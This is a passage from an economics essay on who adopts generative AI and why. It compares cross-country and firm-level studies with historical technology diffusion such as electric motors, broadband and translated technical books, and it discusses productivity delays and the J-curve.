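*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2025) uses estimates of website traffic from the analytics company Semrush because no survey of this kind covers the whole world. By March 2024, people had visited ChatGPT from 209 of 218 economies. The median high-income country had 0.91 visits a month per internet user, 1.6 times as many as the median upper-middle-income country and 5.3 times as many as the median lower-middle-income one. Traffic data don't depend on people's memory of what they did, but they can't distinguish work from leisure, and they miss AI built into other software.

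Liu and Wang related visits per internet user to features of each country between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2024. They left out China and other countries with limited access to ChatGPT. Holding the other features equal, they found that:

- Countries where people aged 20 to 34 made up one percentage point more of the population had 5.3% more visits.
- A score 0.1 higher on a scale of English proficiency from 0 to 1 went with about 12% more visits.
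- Fixed internet connections that were 10% faster went with about 5% more visits, and mobile connections that were 10% faster with about 3% more.
- One percentage point more literate people went with 1.5% more visits.
- A service sector larger by one percentage point of GDP went with 1.1% more visits, and foreign investment larger by the same amount with 0.4% more.

The share of college graduates was also statistically significant, but on the scale Liu and Wang report, a share ten percentage points higher was associated with only 0.5% more visits. Basic literacy and English seem to matter more for chatbot use than degrees do, which is consistent with the weak result for tertiary education in Europe.

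Income is also related to generative AI use much as it is in Europe. When Liu and Wang controlled only for age structure, cities, services and foreign investment, 1% higher GDP per person was associated with 0.74% more visits. The figure fell to 0.31% when they controlled for internet quality instead, and to 0.35% when they controlled for English, education and white-collar jobs. When they included all of these controls, it was −0.04%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

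As with Henseke's result, income adds little once the regression accounts for things it helps pay for, such as fast connections and literacy. Poverty can still be an obstacle, since poor countries have slow connections and fewer literate people partly because they are poor. However, there is some evidence that income itself matters less for chatbots than for older online services. In the same regression for search engines, 1% higher GDP per person was still associated with 0.22% more visits.

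These estimates are less certain than they look. The 670 observations come from about 168 countries measured in four successive quarters, and literacy and English proficiency hardly change within a year. Liu and Wang also filled in missing data with predictions based partly on GDP per person, which makes it harder to separate income from the other features.

The evidence that income predicts AI use also became stronger as use grew. An update under the same title, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), found that GDP per person predicted how fast ChatGPT use rose in the year to April 2025. By then, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7% in low-income ones. These figures cover only people who were already online, so internet access alone does not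 explain the gap.

The number of users grew at similar rates, by 43% in high-income countries, 42% in upper-middle-income countries and 37% in lower-middle-income countries. Growth in visits per user differed more, at 56% in high-income countries and 41% to 44% elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' growth rates imply that visits per user are diverging, although they write that visits per user are converging. As a result, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often in May 2025 as those in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

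### Why American workers use AI more than Europeans

In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with an average of 32% in six European countries, which ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Bick and colleagues asked workers in all seven countries the same questions in 2025 and again in 2026. Skills and internet connections are unlikely to explain large differences between rich countries, where most people have both. Price isn't the reason either, because the main products cost about the same in the United States and Europe.

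They first calculated how much of the gap comes from differences in who works where. Suppose half of American workers have office jobs, and that 60% of office workers and 20% of others use AI. Average use is then 40%. In a European country, suppose 30% have office jobs, and that 50% of office workers and 15% of others use AI, which gives an average of 25.5%. If the Europeans used AI at American rates but kept their own jobs, their average would be

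0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

The mix of jobs accounts for 8 points (40 − 32) of the 14.5-point gap in AI use between the two countries. The other 6.5 points come from Europeans using AI less in the same kind of job.

Differences in workers' age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size account for 6.1 points of the average 10.9-point gap in AI use with the United States, or 55%. About two thirds of this comes from occupation, industry and firm size, and the rest from age, sex and education. Together, these differences explain the whole gap for Sweden but none of it for Britain, where workers' jobs and qualifications should make them use AI slightly more than Americans do.

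Much of the rest seems to reflect how firms treat AI. Bick and colleagues asked employees whether their employer encouraged them to use it, gave them access to a tool or trained them. Among people who got neither tools nor training, 47% of those whose employer encouraged AI used it, compared with 10% of those whose employer did not. Among people who got tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used it. Training made no difference once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools.

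In the United States, 42% of employees had both a generative AI tool from their employer and encouragement to use it, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. When Bick and colleagues considered encouragement together with the mix of workers and firms, the two accounted for over 95% of the gap in AI use with the United States in five of the six countries, and for 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. This overlaps with the 55% accounted for by the mix of workers and firms, because some industries and large firms encourage AI use more.

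Firms that reward good performance and deal with bad performance were more likely to encourage AI use. In Britain in 2023, 20% of firms in the best-managed tenth used AI, compared with 2% in the worst-managed tenth. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026), a summary by the same economists, suggests that if management does drive adoption, Europe may have to close its management gap first.

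It is too early to draw that conclusion. An employer is more likely to encourage AI where it is useful, or where staff have already shown that it works. People who use AI may also notice and remember encouragement that their colleagues ignored. Either would make the effect of encouragement look larger than it is, and Bick and colleagues say that their evidence is a correlation. The calculation shows that the gap is mostly between workplaces that promote AI and those that don't, but it doesn't show how much European use would rise if more managers encouraged it.

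### Employers or workers?

Henseke disagrees with Bick and colleagues about who drives adoption. Henseke stresses workers' education, their abstract tasks and their say in how the organisation works, and believes much adoption is informal. Bick and colleagues stress employers. They found that well-managed firms had more AI users only because those firms promoted AI. If performance pay had led workers to look for useful tools on their own, good management should have predicted use even where firms didn't encourage it.

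Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the surveys' questions. Henseke's didn't cover whether employers encouraged AI use, so he couldn't test whether that mattered. His measure of employees' say in decisions may partly reflect such encouragement, since firms that consult their staff may also promote new tools. The surveys are also about two years apart. In early 2024 many firms had no policy on chatbots, and employees' own curiosity may have mattered more then than in 2026.

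Danish evidence links generative AI use to both workers' skills and employers' policies. Henseke reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 highly exposed occupations and found that non-users most often said they needed training. College-educated workers were much more likely to use ChatGPT. Employers' encouragement also raised use substantially, and their restrictions were another leading barrier. Women were more likely to say they needed training, while men were more likely to say their employer restricted AI. Employers also seemed to affect what people did with it. About 8% of chatbot users said AI had given them entirely new tasks, compared with 17% in workplaces that actively promoted it.

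People say a lack of training holds them back from using AI, but this is weaker evidence than what happens when they get training. Bick and colleagues find that AI training adds nothing once employers encourage AI and supply tools. This suggests that the stated need for training may partly reflect uncertainty about whether the tool is useful or allowed.

Both sides cite the same German study. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in the second half of 2024 and found that 64% used AI tools, but only 20% used them frequently. These figures are high because they include speech recognition, image analysis and robots as well as chatbots. Use depended more on workers' skills than on their workplace or region. Only about a third of users said their employer had introduced the AI tool they used most, which supports Henseke's view. Those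 users used AI more often, received more training and reported larger productivity gains than other users, which supports Bick and colleagues.

Arntz and colleagues conclude that employers lead existing users to use AI more intensively but don't increase the number of users. The second claim is hard to establish from their data, because they asked about the employer's role in introducing the main AI tool a person uses, and non-users have no such tool. So the survey can't show whether an employer's tool would have turned non-users into users.

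The studies also differ in which AI use they attribute to employers and which to workers. Suppose a manager tells her staff to try AI, and one of them opens a free chatbot. Arntz and colleagues would count this as informal use, because the employer didn't introduce the tool. Bick and colleagues would count it as use that the employer encouraged. Such cases are common, since almost half of the employees who had encouragement but no tools or training used AI. Most users could therefore have chosen their own tool even if employers explain most of the difference between countries.

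### What firms and industries need

Surveys of firms provide some evidence on the investments that complement AI use. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. In industries that had employed more IT specialists and provided more IT training, more firms used AI and more used at least three kinds of it. Investment in organisational capital, meaning a firm's management and ways of working, had a similar link with AI use, as did public support for research. Cette and colleagues measured all of these before 2021, so the spread of AI since then can't have caused them.

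Fewer firms used AI where many complained of missing data, a lack of expertise or incompatible systems. This link grew stronger over time, while the link with worries about cost, law and privacy weakened. Plausibly, firms first decide whether AI is allowed and affordable, and then find that their records are disorganized. But firms may notice such problems only once they try to use AI, so the complaints are a less reliable guide than the earlier investments.

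Regulation also predicted AI use. Use was lower in industries that bought heavily from suppliers protected from competition, and in industries with high staff turnover where hiring and firing were difficult. It was also lower where digital markets were heavily regulated.

Cette and colleagues found that firms were most likely to use AI where more workers were aged 25 to 49, and less likely where many were under 25 or over 50. Liu and Wang found that web traffic is highest in countries with many young adults. These results seem to conflict, but web traffic includes students and people using ChatGPT at home, whereas Cette and colleagues counted firms. Young workers may use chatbots every day without influencing what their employers buy.

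### Which old predictors reappear

Most of the features that predicted use of earlier technologies in Comin and Hobijn's study of industrial countries also predict use of generative AI, but their relative importance has changed.

| Predictor | Earlier technologies | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor technology | Helped in transport and mass communication, but had no clear effect in telecommunications | By far the strongest predictor in Europe; internet speed and 4G coverage matter worldwide |
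| Education | Modest effect, clearest for electricity, mass communication and PCs | Large differences between workers; literacy and English matter between countries, tertiary education much less |
| Income | Strongest predictor, even with education held equal | Strong by itself, but close to zero once internet or computer use and skills are held equal |
| Openness to the world economy | Small positive effect of trade | Small positive effect of foreign investment |
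| Politics and regulation | Lower use under military regimes and where established producers could resist | Lower use by firms where rules limit competition or make it hard to reorganise staff |

The rows are measured differently, so the table is better for comparing what matters most within each column than for comparing the columns with each other. The change for predecessor technologies is the most convincing, because generative AI needs a computer or phone and an internet connection, while the telephone didn't need the telegraph.

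Income may have mattered more for earlier technologies than for generative AI because someone had to buy each ship, car or telephone, whereas a chatbot can be free to anyone with a device and an internet connection. But firms still have to pay for data, systems and staff time, and Bick and colleagues found that more firms use AI in the richer countries of Europe.

The old regressions omit management and encouragement because nobody had measured them for the century of steel mills and railways. These two factors may account for the large part of the differences that Comin and Hobijn could not explain. That would fit Cohen and Levinthal's emphasis on how knowledge moves within firms.

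Henseke expects his 2024 figures to go out of date quickly, but thinks the pattern of who uses AI will last. It still held in Bick and colleagues' surveys of 2025 and 2026, in which university graduates were 25 percentage points more likely than other workers to use AI, and people aged 45 or under were 14 points more likely than older people. Between the two surveys, use rose by 3.6 points in the United States but by no more than 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy, the three countries where it was already lowest.

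## Whether skills and earlier technologies cause faster adoption

Henseke found that AI use rises most steeply with exposure in countries where many people work at computers, but that doesn't mean a government could raise AI use by buying computers. Suppose good government raises a country's computer use by 10 percentage points and, separately, its AI use by 5. Across countries, AI use would then rise by half a point for each point of computer use, even if computers had no effect on AI use. Income and the mix of industries could create a similar misleading correlation, since each affects schooling, computer use and AI use.

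### Countries that are quick with everything

The close link between countries' lags in electricity and in PCs is typical. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) compared about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years and found that countries' rankings were very highly correlated from one technology to the next. Lagging countries closed about 4% of the gap each year, but by the time they caught up, the leaders were usually ahead in something newer. With rankings this stable, almost any earlier technology will predict AI use, probably even one that AI doesn't depend on, such as tractors.

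The pattern may be very old. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) describes data that Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong assembled for 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500. They recorded which of the most advanced technologies of the day people had in the territory of each modern country. The list has 12 technologies for the first two dates and 24 for the third. A score of 1 means the inhabitants had all of them, and 0 means they had none.

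| Average score | 1000 BC | AD 0 | AD 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Asia | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Africa | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| America | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Oceania | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The continents kept the same order for 2,500 years, apart from a tie between Europe and Asia. The scores for 1500 are not comparable with the earlier ones because the list of technologies changed. Continental averages also leave out large differences between countries and between fields. In 1500, scores within Asia ranged from 0.07 to 0.88, and many countries were well ahead in one field, such as farming or transport, and behind in another.

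Two explanations fit this persistence equally well. Something lasting, such as geography or institutions, may lead a country to adopt every technology quickly, in which case computer and AI adoption are correlated only because they share a cause. Or each technology may help people master the next, as the theory of absorptive capacity implies, so that an early lead persists. Telling these explanations apart requires cases where a technology or skill spread for reasons unrelated to the place's other characteristics.

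### Broadband in Norway

In the late 1990s, Norway's parliament decided to bring broadband to the whole country, but limited money and difficult terrain, with its mountains and fjords, meant that some municipalities got it years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) uses these delays to study firms and workers in 428 municipalities from 2001 to 2007. It compares each municipality with its own past and with other municipalities in the same year. All the municipalities had the same national laws and economy, so those can't explain the results.

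The method would fail if broadband had gone first to places that were about to grow anyway. Until 2002, the more urban areas got it sooner. Otherwise, the timing was unrelated to a municipality's industries, its workers' skills or its earlier wage growth. Leaving out the biggest cities did not change the findings.

When the share of households that could get broadband rose by 10 percentage points, an extra 2.3% of firms adopted it, and firms produced about 0.4% more with the same inputs. The same 10-point rise increased graduates' hourly wages by about 0.2% and their employment rate by 0.2 points, but lowered the wages of people who had not finished high school by 0.1%. Akerman and colleagues estimate that by 2007 graduates earned 1.8% more than they would have without the rollout. This is probably because broadband helps people with abstract work, such as solving problems, and replaces some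 routine work.

Akerman and colleagues also conclude that firms with more graduates and computers adopted broadband faster. The table splits the firms in each industry at the median share of graduates.

| Industry | Share of graduates | Extra firms adopting per 10 points of coverage (%) | Workers using PCs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Low | 1.7 | 32 |
| Manufacturing | High | 2.0 | 56 |
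| Wholesale | Low | 2.1 | 57 |
| Wholesale | High | 2.4 | 73 |
| Services | Low | 1.5 | 65 |
| Services | High | 1.8 | 96 |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three industries, but it is only 0.3 points in each, and the standard error of the estimate for all firms together is 0.4. The government also decided where broadband went but not where graduates worked, and firms with many graduates had more computers and produced more, either of which could have made them adopt broadband faster. The rollout is therefore weak evidence that skills speed up adoption, though it is good evidence that infrastructure leads firms to use a technology and fairly good evidence that the benefits also depend on having skilled workers.

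### Undersea cables in Africa

The best-known study of this kind in poorer countries provides much weaker evidence. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen (2019) examined the undersea internet cables that reached Africa's coasts around 2010. Because the cables arrived at different times, the researchers could compare connected and unconnected places before and after the cables' arrival. They found that fast internet raised employment, mainly in skilled occupations.

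Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reran the analysis behind this result with the original materials and reproduced most of it. Roodman (2024), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, changed some of the methods and no longer found most of the effects. He located the surveyed places differently, corrected for a change of satellites in the night-time lights data, and redrew the zone that counted as connected. He argues that the original zone had no clear technical basis and was narrower than most of the data could resolve.

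Sangnier's finding that the published numbers largely follow from the data and methods is compatible with Roodman's finding that other reasonable methods give different numbers. Roodman's matters more for whether the cables created jobs, and it leaves the original result too doubtful to rely on. Even if that result held, it was about employment, so it would not show that one technology speeds up the adoption of the next.

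*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) cites an estimate by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, that 60% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa live within range of mobile broadband but don't use mobile internet. GSMA attributes this to cost, low literacy and a lack of suitable devices. More cables and masts alone would do little to get these people online.

### Technical books in Meiji Japan

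A country can also lack technical books in a language its people can read. In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, according to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025). Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese translators had no words for many of the new machines, so the government produced a large dictionary of technical terms. It also paid for translations and employed 74% of the translators. Japan's national library held 706 technical books in Japanese from before 1880, and 2,823 by 1890.

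To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues worked out which industries had most to learn from them. They compared the words in each industry's technical manuals with the words in British patents from 1780 to 1852:

relevance = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

P lists how often each word or two-word phrase appears in the patents, and M does the same for the manuals. Both give less weight to words that are common everywhere. The score is 0 if the patents and manuals share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead and spices were near the bottom, at about 0.007.

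Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher had annual export growth that was 12 percentage points higher and annual productivity growth that was 1.2 points higher. In the rest of the world, industries with higher scores tended to increase their exports more slowly.

Juhász and colleagues argue that regions speaking the four main technical languages followed the same pattern as Japan, but this is true only in comparison with regions that lacked the books. Their estimates imply that, within the four-language regions, exports grew just 0.8 points a year faster in an industry with a score one standard deviation higher. They suggest the effect was larger in Japan because Japan had more to learn.

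The timing is more persuasive. From 1875 to 1880, the Japanese industries with most to learn from British patents grew more slowly than the others. The relationship reversed around 1890, just after the surge in translation, and was clearly positive by 1895. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and begun its political reforms in 1868, so neither explains why the change came so late. Literacy changes too slowly to explain the sudden reversal. But only one country made this switch, and anything else that began helping the same industries in the 1880s would produce the same pattern. Juhász and colleagues could rule out some alternatives, such as a late switch to steam power, but not all.

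Some historians credit Japan's success to the literacy it had achieved before 1868. If they are right, neither literacy nor technical books would have done much for modern industry without the other. The study can't confirm this, because literacy did not vary in the comparison.

In China, access to technical books was not enough to raise incomes much. The country's stock of these books grew from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet income per person in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies. They also cite Michela Giorcelli and Bo Li's finding that Chinese firms that received direct Soviet technical support did better than firms that did not. Advice from people who know a technology may help firms in ways that manuals can't.

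Of these cases, Japan's most closely resembles what people hope AI can do, which is supply missing skills. It suggests that cheap translation could be very valuable where people can already read, find capital and start businesses.

### Remote work and generative AI

Only one of these studies, Schubert's *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), tests whether an earlier technology speeds up the adoption of generative AI. It examines whether American firms that took up remote work during the pandemic later adopted AI faster. Remote work could help because it makes firms put their records online, buy cloud services and hire people who can run them, all of which AI also requires.

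Firms that like new technology may adopt both remote work and generative AI, so a simple comparison would mislead. Schubert looked for firms that local competition for staff had pushed into remote work. For example, an insurer has jobs that people can do from home. If it recruits in a city where many other employers have such jobs too, it has to offer remote work to compete, while an insurer in a city of factories and hospitals faces less pressure. Because the cities may differ in other ways, he controlled for the general effect of each kind of city and for how well each firm's own jobs suit remote work. This isolates the extra pressure that comes from the combination of the two. He measured both the city's mix of jobs and the firm's own in 2019, before the pandemic.

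The effect of remote work is then a ratio. Suppose the extra push raises the share of a firm's job advertisements that offer remote work by 5 percentage points, and the share that mention generative AI by 0.2 points:

0.2 / 5 = 0.04 points of AI for each point of remote work

These inputs are invented, but the result is close to Schubert's estimate from 87,032 firms. He found that a ten-percentage-point increase in remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI by about 0.4 points in the year to September 2024. The effect was 0.7 points when he compared occupations within the same firm. This comparison helps rule out a firm's general enthusiasm for technology as the explanation, because that would affect the whole firm, not just the jobs that went remote.

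An effect of 0.4 points is very large, since only 0.09% of the average firm's advertisements mentioned generative AI. It can't hold for every firm. About 6% of the average firm's advertisements offered remote work. If each of those six points added 0.04 points to the share mentioning AI, remote work alone would produce a share of 0.24%, more than twice the actual one. The estimate may be right for the minority of firms that offered remote work only because of the pressure, or it may be too high. Schubert's result for whether a firm mentioned AI at all is easier to believe. Ten points more remote hiring raised the probability of any mention by 0.9 points, from an average of 3.6%.

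The estimate is also more than eleven times as large as the simple correlation. Schubert explains the gap by arguing that firms that chose remote work freely were otherwise less inclined to adopt AI. That is possible, but the usual concern is the opposite, that firms keen to adopt one technology also adopt others.

The design assumes that the push affects AI only through remote work. If half of the 0.2 points in the example came about in some other way, the true effect would be half as large. This could happen because jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that generative AI can help with. An insurer surrounded by other office employers may therefore find it easier to hire people who know AI, or may copy its neighbours, whether or not anyone works from home. Schubert accounts for how exposed each firm's jobs are to AI, but his main estimates don't account for the possibility that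 exposed firms learn more in cities full of other exposed firms.

He did test for several other problems:

- The push did not predict changes in firms' hiring for AI skills, advanced degrees or remote work between 2017 and 2019. This counts against a lasting taste for technology, but not against a reaction that began with ChatGPT.
- Using long commutes instead of competing employers as the source of pressure gave a similar result, of about 0.5 points.
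- Leaving out technology firms halved the effect across firms, to 0.2 points, but hardly changed the effect within them.
- Leaving out San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle reduced one version of the estimate from 0.8 to 0.5 points.

The effect is therefore probably real but smaller than the headline figure. It also concerns what firms advertise, not what their staff do.

Skills seem to matter here too. Remote work led firms to hire more managers and people with data skills, and it raised AI hiring most in firms that already had such people. In investor calls where companies said they had adopted generative AI, 47% credited earlier work in machine learning or analytics, and 44% credited existing data systems. As in Norway, though, skills were not assigned at random, so firms that had them may also have differed in other ways.

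The effect was about two and a half times as large in firms that later ordered staff back to the office, which fits the idea of a ladder less well. Schubert infers that remote work had gone badly at these firms and that they turned to AI to make up for it. If so, the failure of an earlier technology can also speed up adoption of the next one.

### From firms and towns to countries

Norway's government supplied broadband, Japan's supplied books, and the pandemic brought remote work, but none of these studies examines a change in how much schooling people had. They show only that skills differed between the people or firms that benefited more and those that benefited less. The causal evidence is therefore better for earlier technologies than for education, and the causal evidence on education mostly concerns who gains from a technology once it has arrived.

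Comparing places within one country removes national differences in law, culture and government, so these results are more trustworthy than comparisons between countries. But it also misses any effect a programme has on the whole country at once. One firm can hire data specialists at the going wage, but if every firm tries to, the wage rises and some firms go without. A firm that gains from AI may also be taking customers from a rival, which helps the firm more than the country. Akerman and colleagues got similar results when they used 46 large regions instead of 428 municipalities, so competition between neighbouring towns does not fully explain their findings, but their method would still miss effects that reached all of Norway equally.

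Norway and the United States also already had reliable electricity, widespread schooling and many computers. If broadband mainly helps graduates, a country with few graduates should gain less from it than Norway did. That is a reasonable guess, but it uses differences between Norwegian workers to predict differences between countries. A country that expands broadband may train more graduates in response, or lose graduates to richer countries.

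The results apply best to firms that build AI into their work, where data systems and technical staff matter. They are a poor guide to how many people will try a free chatbot on their phones. Computers probably cause some of the higher AI use that Henseke found in heavily computerised countries, but the size of the effect is unknown. A government that supplied computers without people trained to use them should expect a smaller increase in AI use than his correlation suggests.

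## How long widespread use takes to raise productivity

A country can use a technology widely for years before its productivity rises much. American manufacturers began running machines with electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity began to grow rapidly only after 1919. The economist Paul David made this delay famous by comparing electric power with computers. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the delay mainly to the time manufacturers took to rebuild their factories around the motor.

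### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

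At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. A mill no longer had to stand next to a river or get coal delivered, but the work inside it hardly changed.

In the 1890s some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, so they could switch off one department while the others kept running. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs.

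The big gains came when firms gave every machine its own motor. They could then remove the shafts and arrange machines in the order of the work, with overhead cranes to move materials. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker wrote that manufacturers often reported getting 20% to 30% more output from the same machines, workers and floor space. These manufacturers were enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

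Factory buildings changed last. Factories that no longer had to support heavy shafts could be light, single-storey buildings where materials moved in a straight line. These buildings spread in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first motors. The table combines Devine's figures with David and Wright's estimate for electricity's share in 1919.

| Year | Share of factory machine power from electric motors | Manufacturing output per hour (1899 = 100) |
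|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

Output per hour rose more in the 1920s than in the previous two decades combined. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades.

From 1904, most engineers expected individual motors to become standard for large machines. Manufacturers waited to adopt them because their old factories still worked, and replacing them rarely paid. Electricity from power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. The price fell partly because utilities were no longer regulated by individual towns and could build regional networks.

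Expensive labour contributed to the surge alongside electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried to keep workers longer. David and Wright point out that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a cause that affected all of manufacturing. Electric motors and expensive labour both fit that description, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the surge was due to motors.

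Britain electrified its factories later than the United States, but faster. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright think latecomers can move quickly because they copy a finished system and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. But British manufacturing's total factor productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. They suggest this was partly because American high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines, while Britain let apprenticeships decline without replacing them. If they are right, a country can catch up in using a technology and still gain less from it.

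### Steam and computers

Steam took even longer to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

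Steam's delay had a different cause from electricity's. Early steam engines burned so much coal that water power remained competitive for decades, and in 1830 the two still supplied equal amounts of power. The cost per horsepower of running a steam engine in a Lancashire textile mill was the same in 1830 as in 1800, then fell by about 60% by 1870 as better boilers made high-pressure engines practical. Steam users were largely waiting for a better engine, whereas many factories that could have used electric motors had no reason yet to rebuild. Generative AI has improved so quickly that its users are more likely to face a delay like electricity's.

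The delay was shorter for computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". According to Crafts's figures, information technology added about 0.7 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, 0.9 points in the early 1990s and 1.8 points between 1996 and 2001. Even 0.7 points is more than steam ever added in a year, so Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected such large gains so early.

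Over 40% of the contribution to productivity growth in the late 1990s came from making computers and other equipment more efficiently, rather than from using them. Countries that imported their computers benefited from lower prices but missed that part of the productivity gain.

The apparent rough halving of the three delays, from 80 years to 40 to about 25, depends on counting computers from 1973, when the first microprocessor-based computer appeared. Counting from the commercial mainframes of the early 1950s, computers took over 40 years, as long as electricity. David and Wright themselves warn against using the history of electric motors to predict the path of computers, because that path depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Their warning applies to AI for the same reason.

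### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that the national accounts miss many of the complementary investments that a general-purpose technology requires. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making these investments and too high when they pay off. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, like a J.

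Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. Ten of them stop their normal work for a year to reorganise the firm's records and procedures around AI. The new system then adds $400,000 a year to output for three years, after which it is obsolete.

| | Before | Year of reorganisation | Each of the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
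| Workers reorganising | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.4 million |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $104,000 |
| Output including the reorganisation | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $10.4 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises to 4% above its starting level. The workers were as productive as ever in the year of reorganisation, but they produced $1 million worth of new procedures instead of $1 million worth of goods. The later $400,000 a year is the return on that investment. At an interest rate of 10%, three years of that return have a present value of almost exactly $1 million, so the firm has only broken even, and any true productivity gain would have to be in addition to this return.

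For a whole economy, the yearly error for one technology is

true growth − measured growth = h × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here h is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of measured investment, and s is measured investment as a share of output. Suppose measured investment in AI is 1% of output and each dollar of it requires three dollars of hidden investment. If investment is growing by 40% a year and the stock of AI capital by 20%, official figures understate productivity growth by 3 × 1% × (40% − 20%) = 0.6 percentage points a year. If investment growth then slows to 10% while the stock still grows by 20%, the figures overstate productivity growth by 0.3 points.

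Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for useful procedures even if accountants don't count them. By their estimate, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, mostly because of software. They thought the effect of AI was still small. The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly, since overpriced shares would look like hidden capital.

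The theory also has a weakness as a defence of AI. A technology that needs time and one that disappoints both start with high spending and low measured productivity, and only a later rise in productivity distinguishes them.

Some of the early losses are also real. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used surveys for 2017 and 2021 to study tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses. Those that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.3% lower total factor productivity, at least at first. A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI use, gave a loss of about 44%, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider a loss that large typical.

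Stocks of unfinished goods also grew, which suggests disruption on the factory floor. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Early adopters later grew faster than other firms, especially if they were young. But this finding covers only firms that survived, and the study looks at older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict demand or faults.

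### Are firms that use AI more productive?

Outside the United States, the broadest evidence comes from official surveys of firms. The OECD paper *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) analysed data from 15 countries for 2017 to 2023. Firms that used AI were between 7.7% (France) and 31% (Belgium) more productive than similar firms that didn't.

Most of this advantage may not be due to AI. When Calvino and colleagues also accounted for workers' skills and firms' other digital tools, AI users had a statistically clear advantage in only two of ten countries. An earlier OECD study of 11 countries, *A portrait of AI adopters across countries*, likewise found that skills, fast internet and other digital technologies seemed critical to AI users' advantage.

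These results have two possible explanations. Well-run firms with skilled staff may have been more productive already and simply adopted AI sooner. Or AI may raise productivity only in combination with skills and good data, in which case comparing firms with equally good skills and data understates AI's contribution. Either way, a firm that buys AI but lacks skilled staff and good data probably won't become as productive as today's users. The surveys mostly predate the boom in generative AI, so they provide little evidence about chatbots or agents.

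### What has happened since ChatGPT

One would expect generative AI to raise output first in programming, because programmers took it up early and models are good at it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

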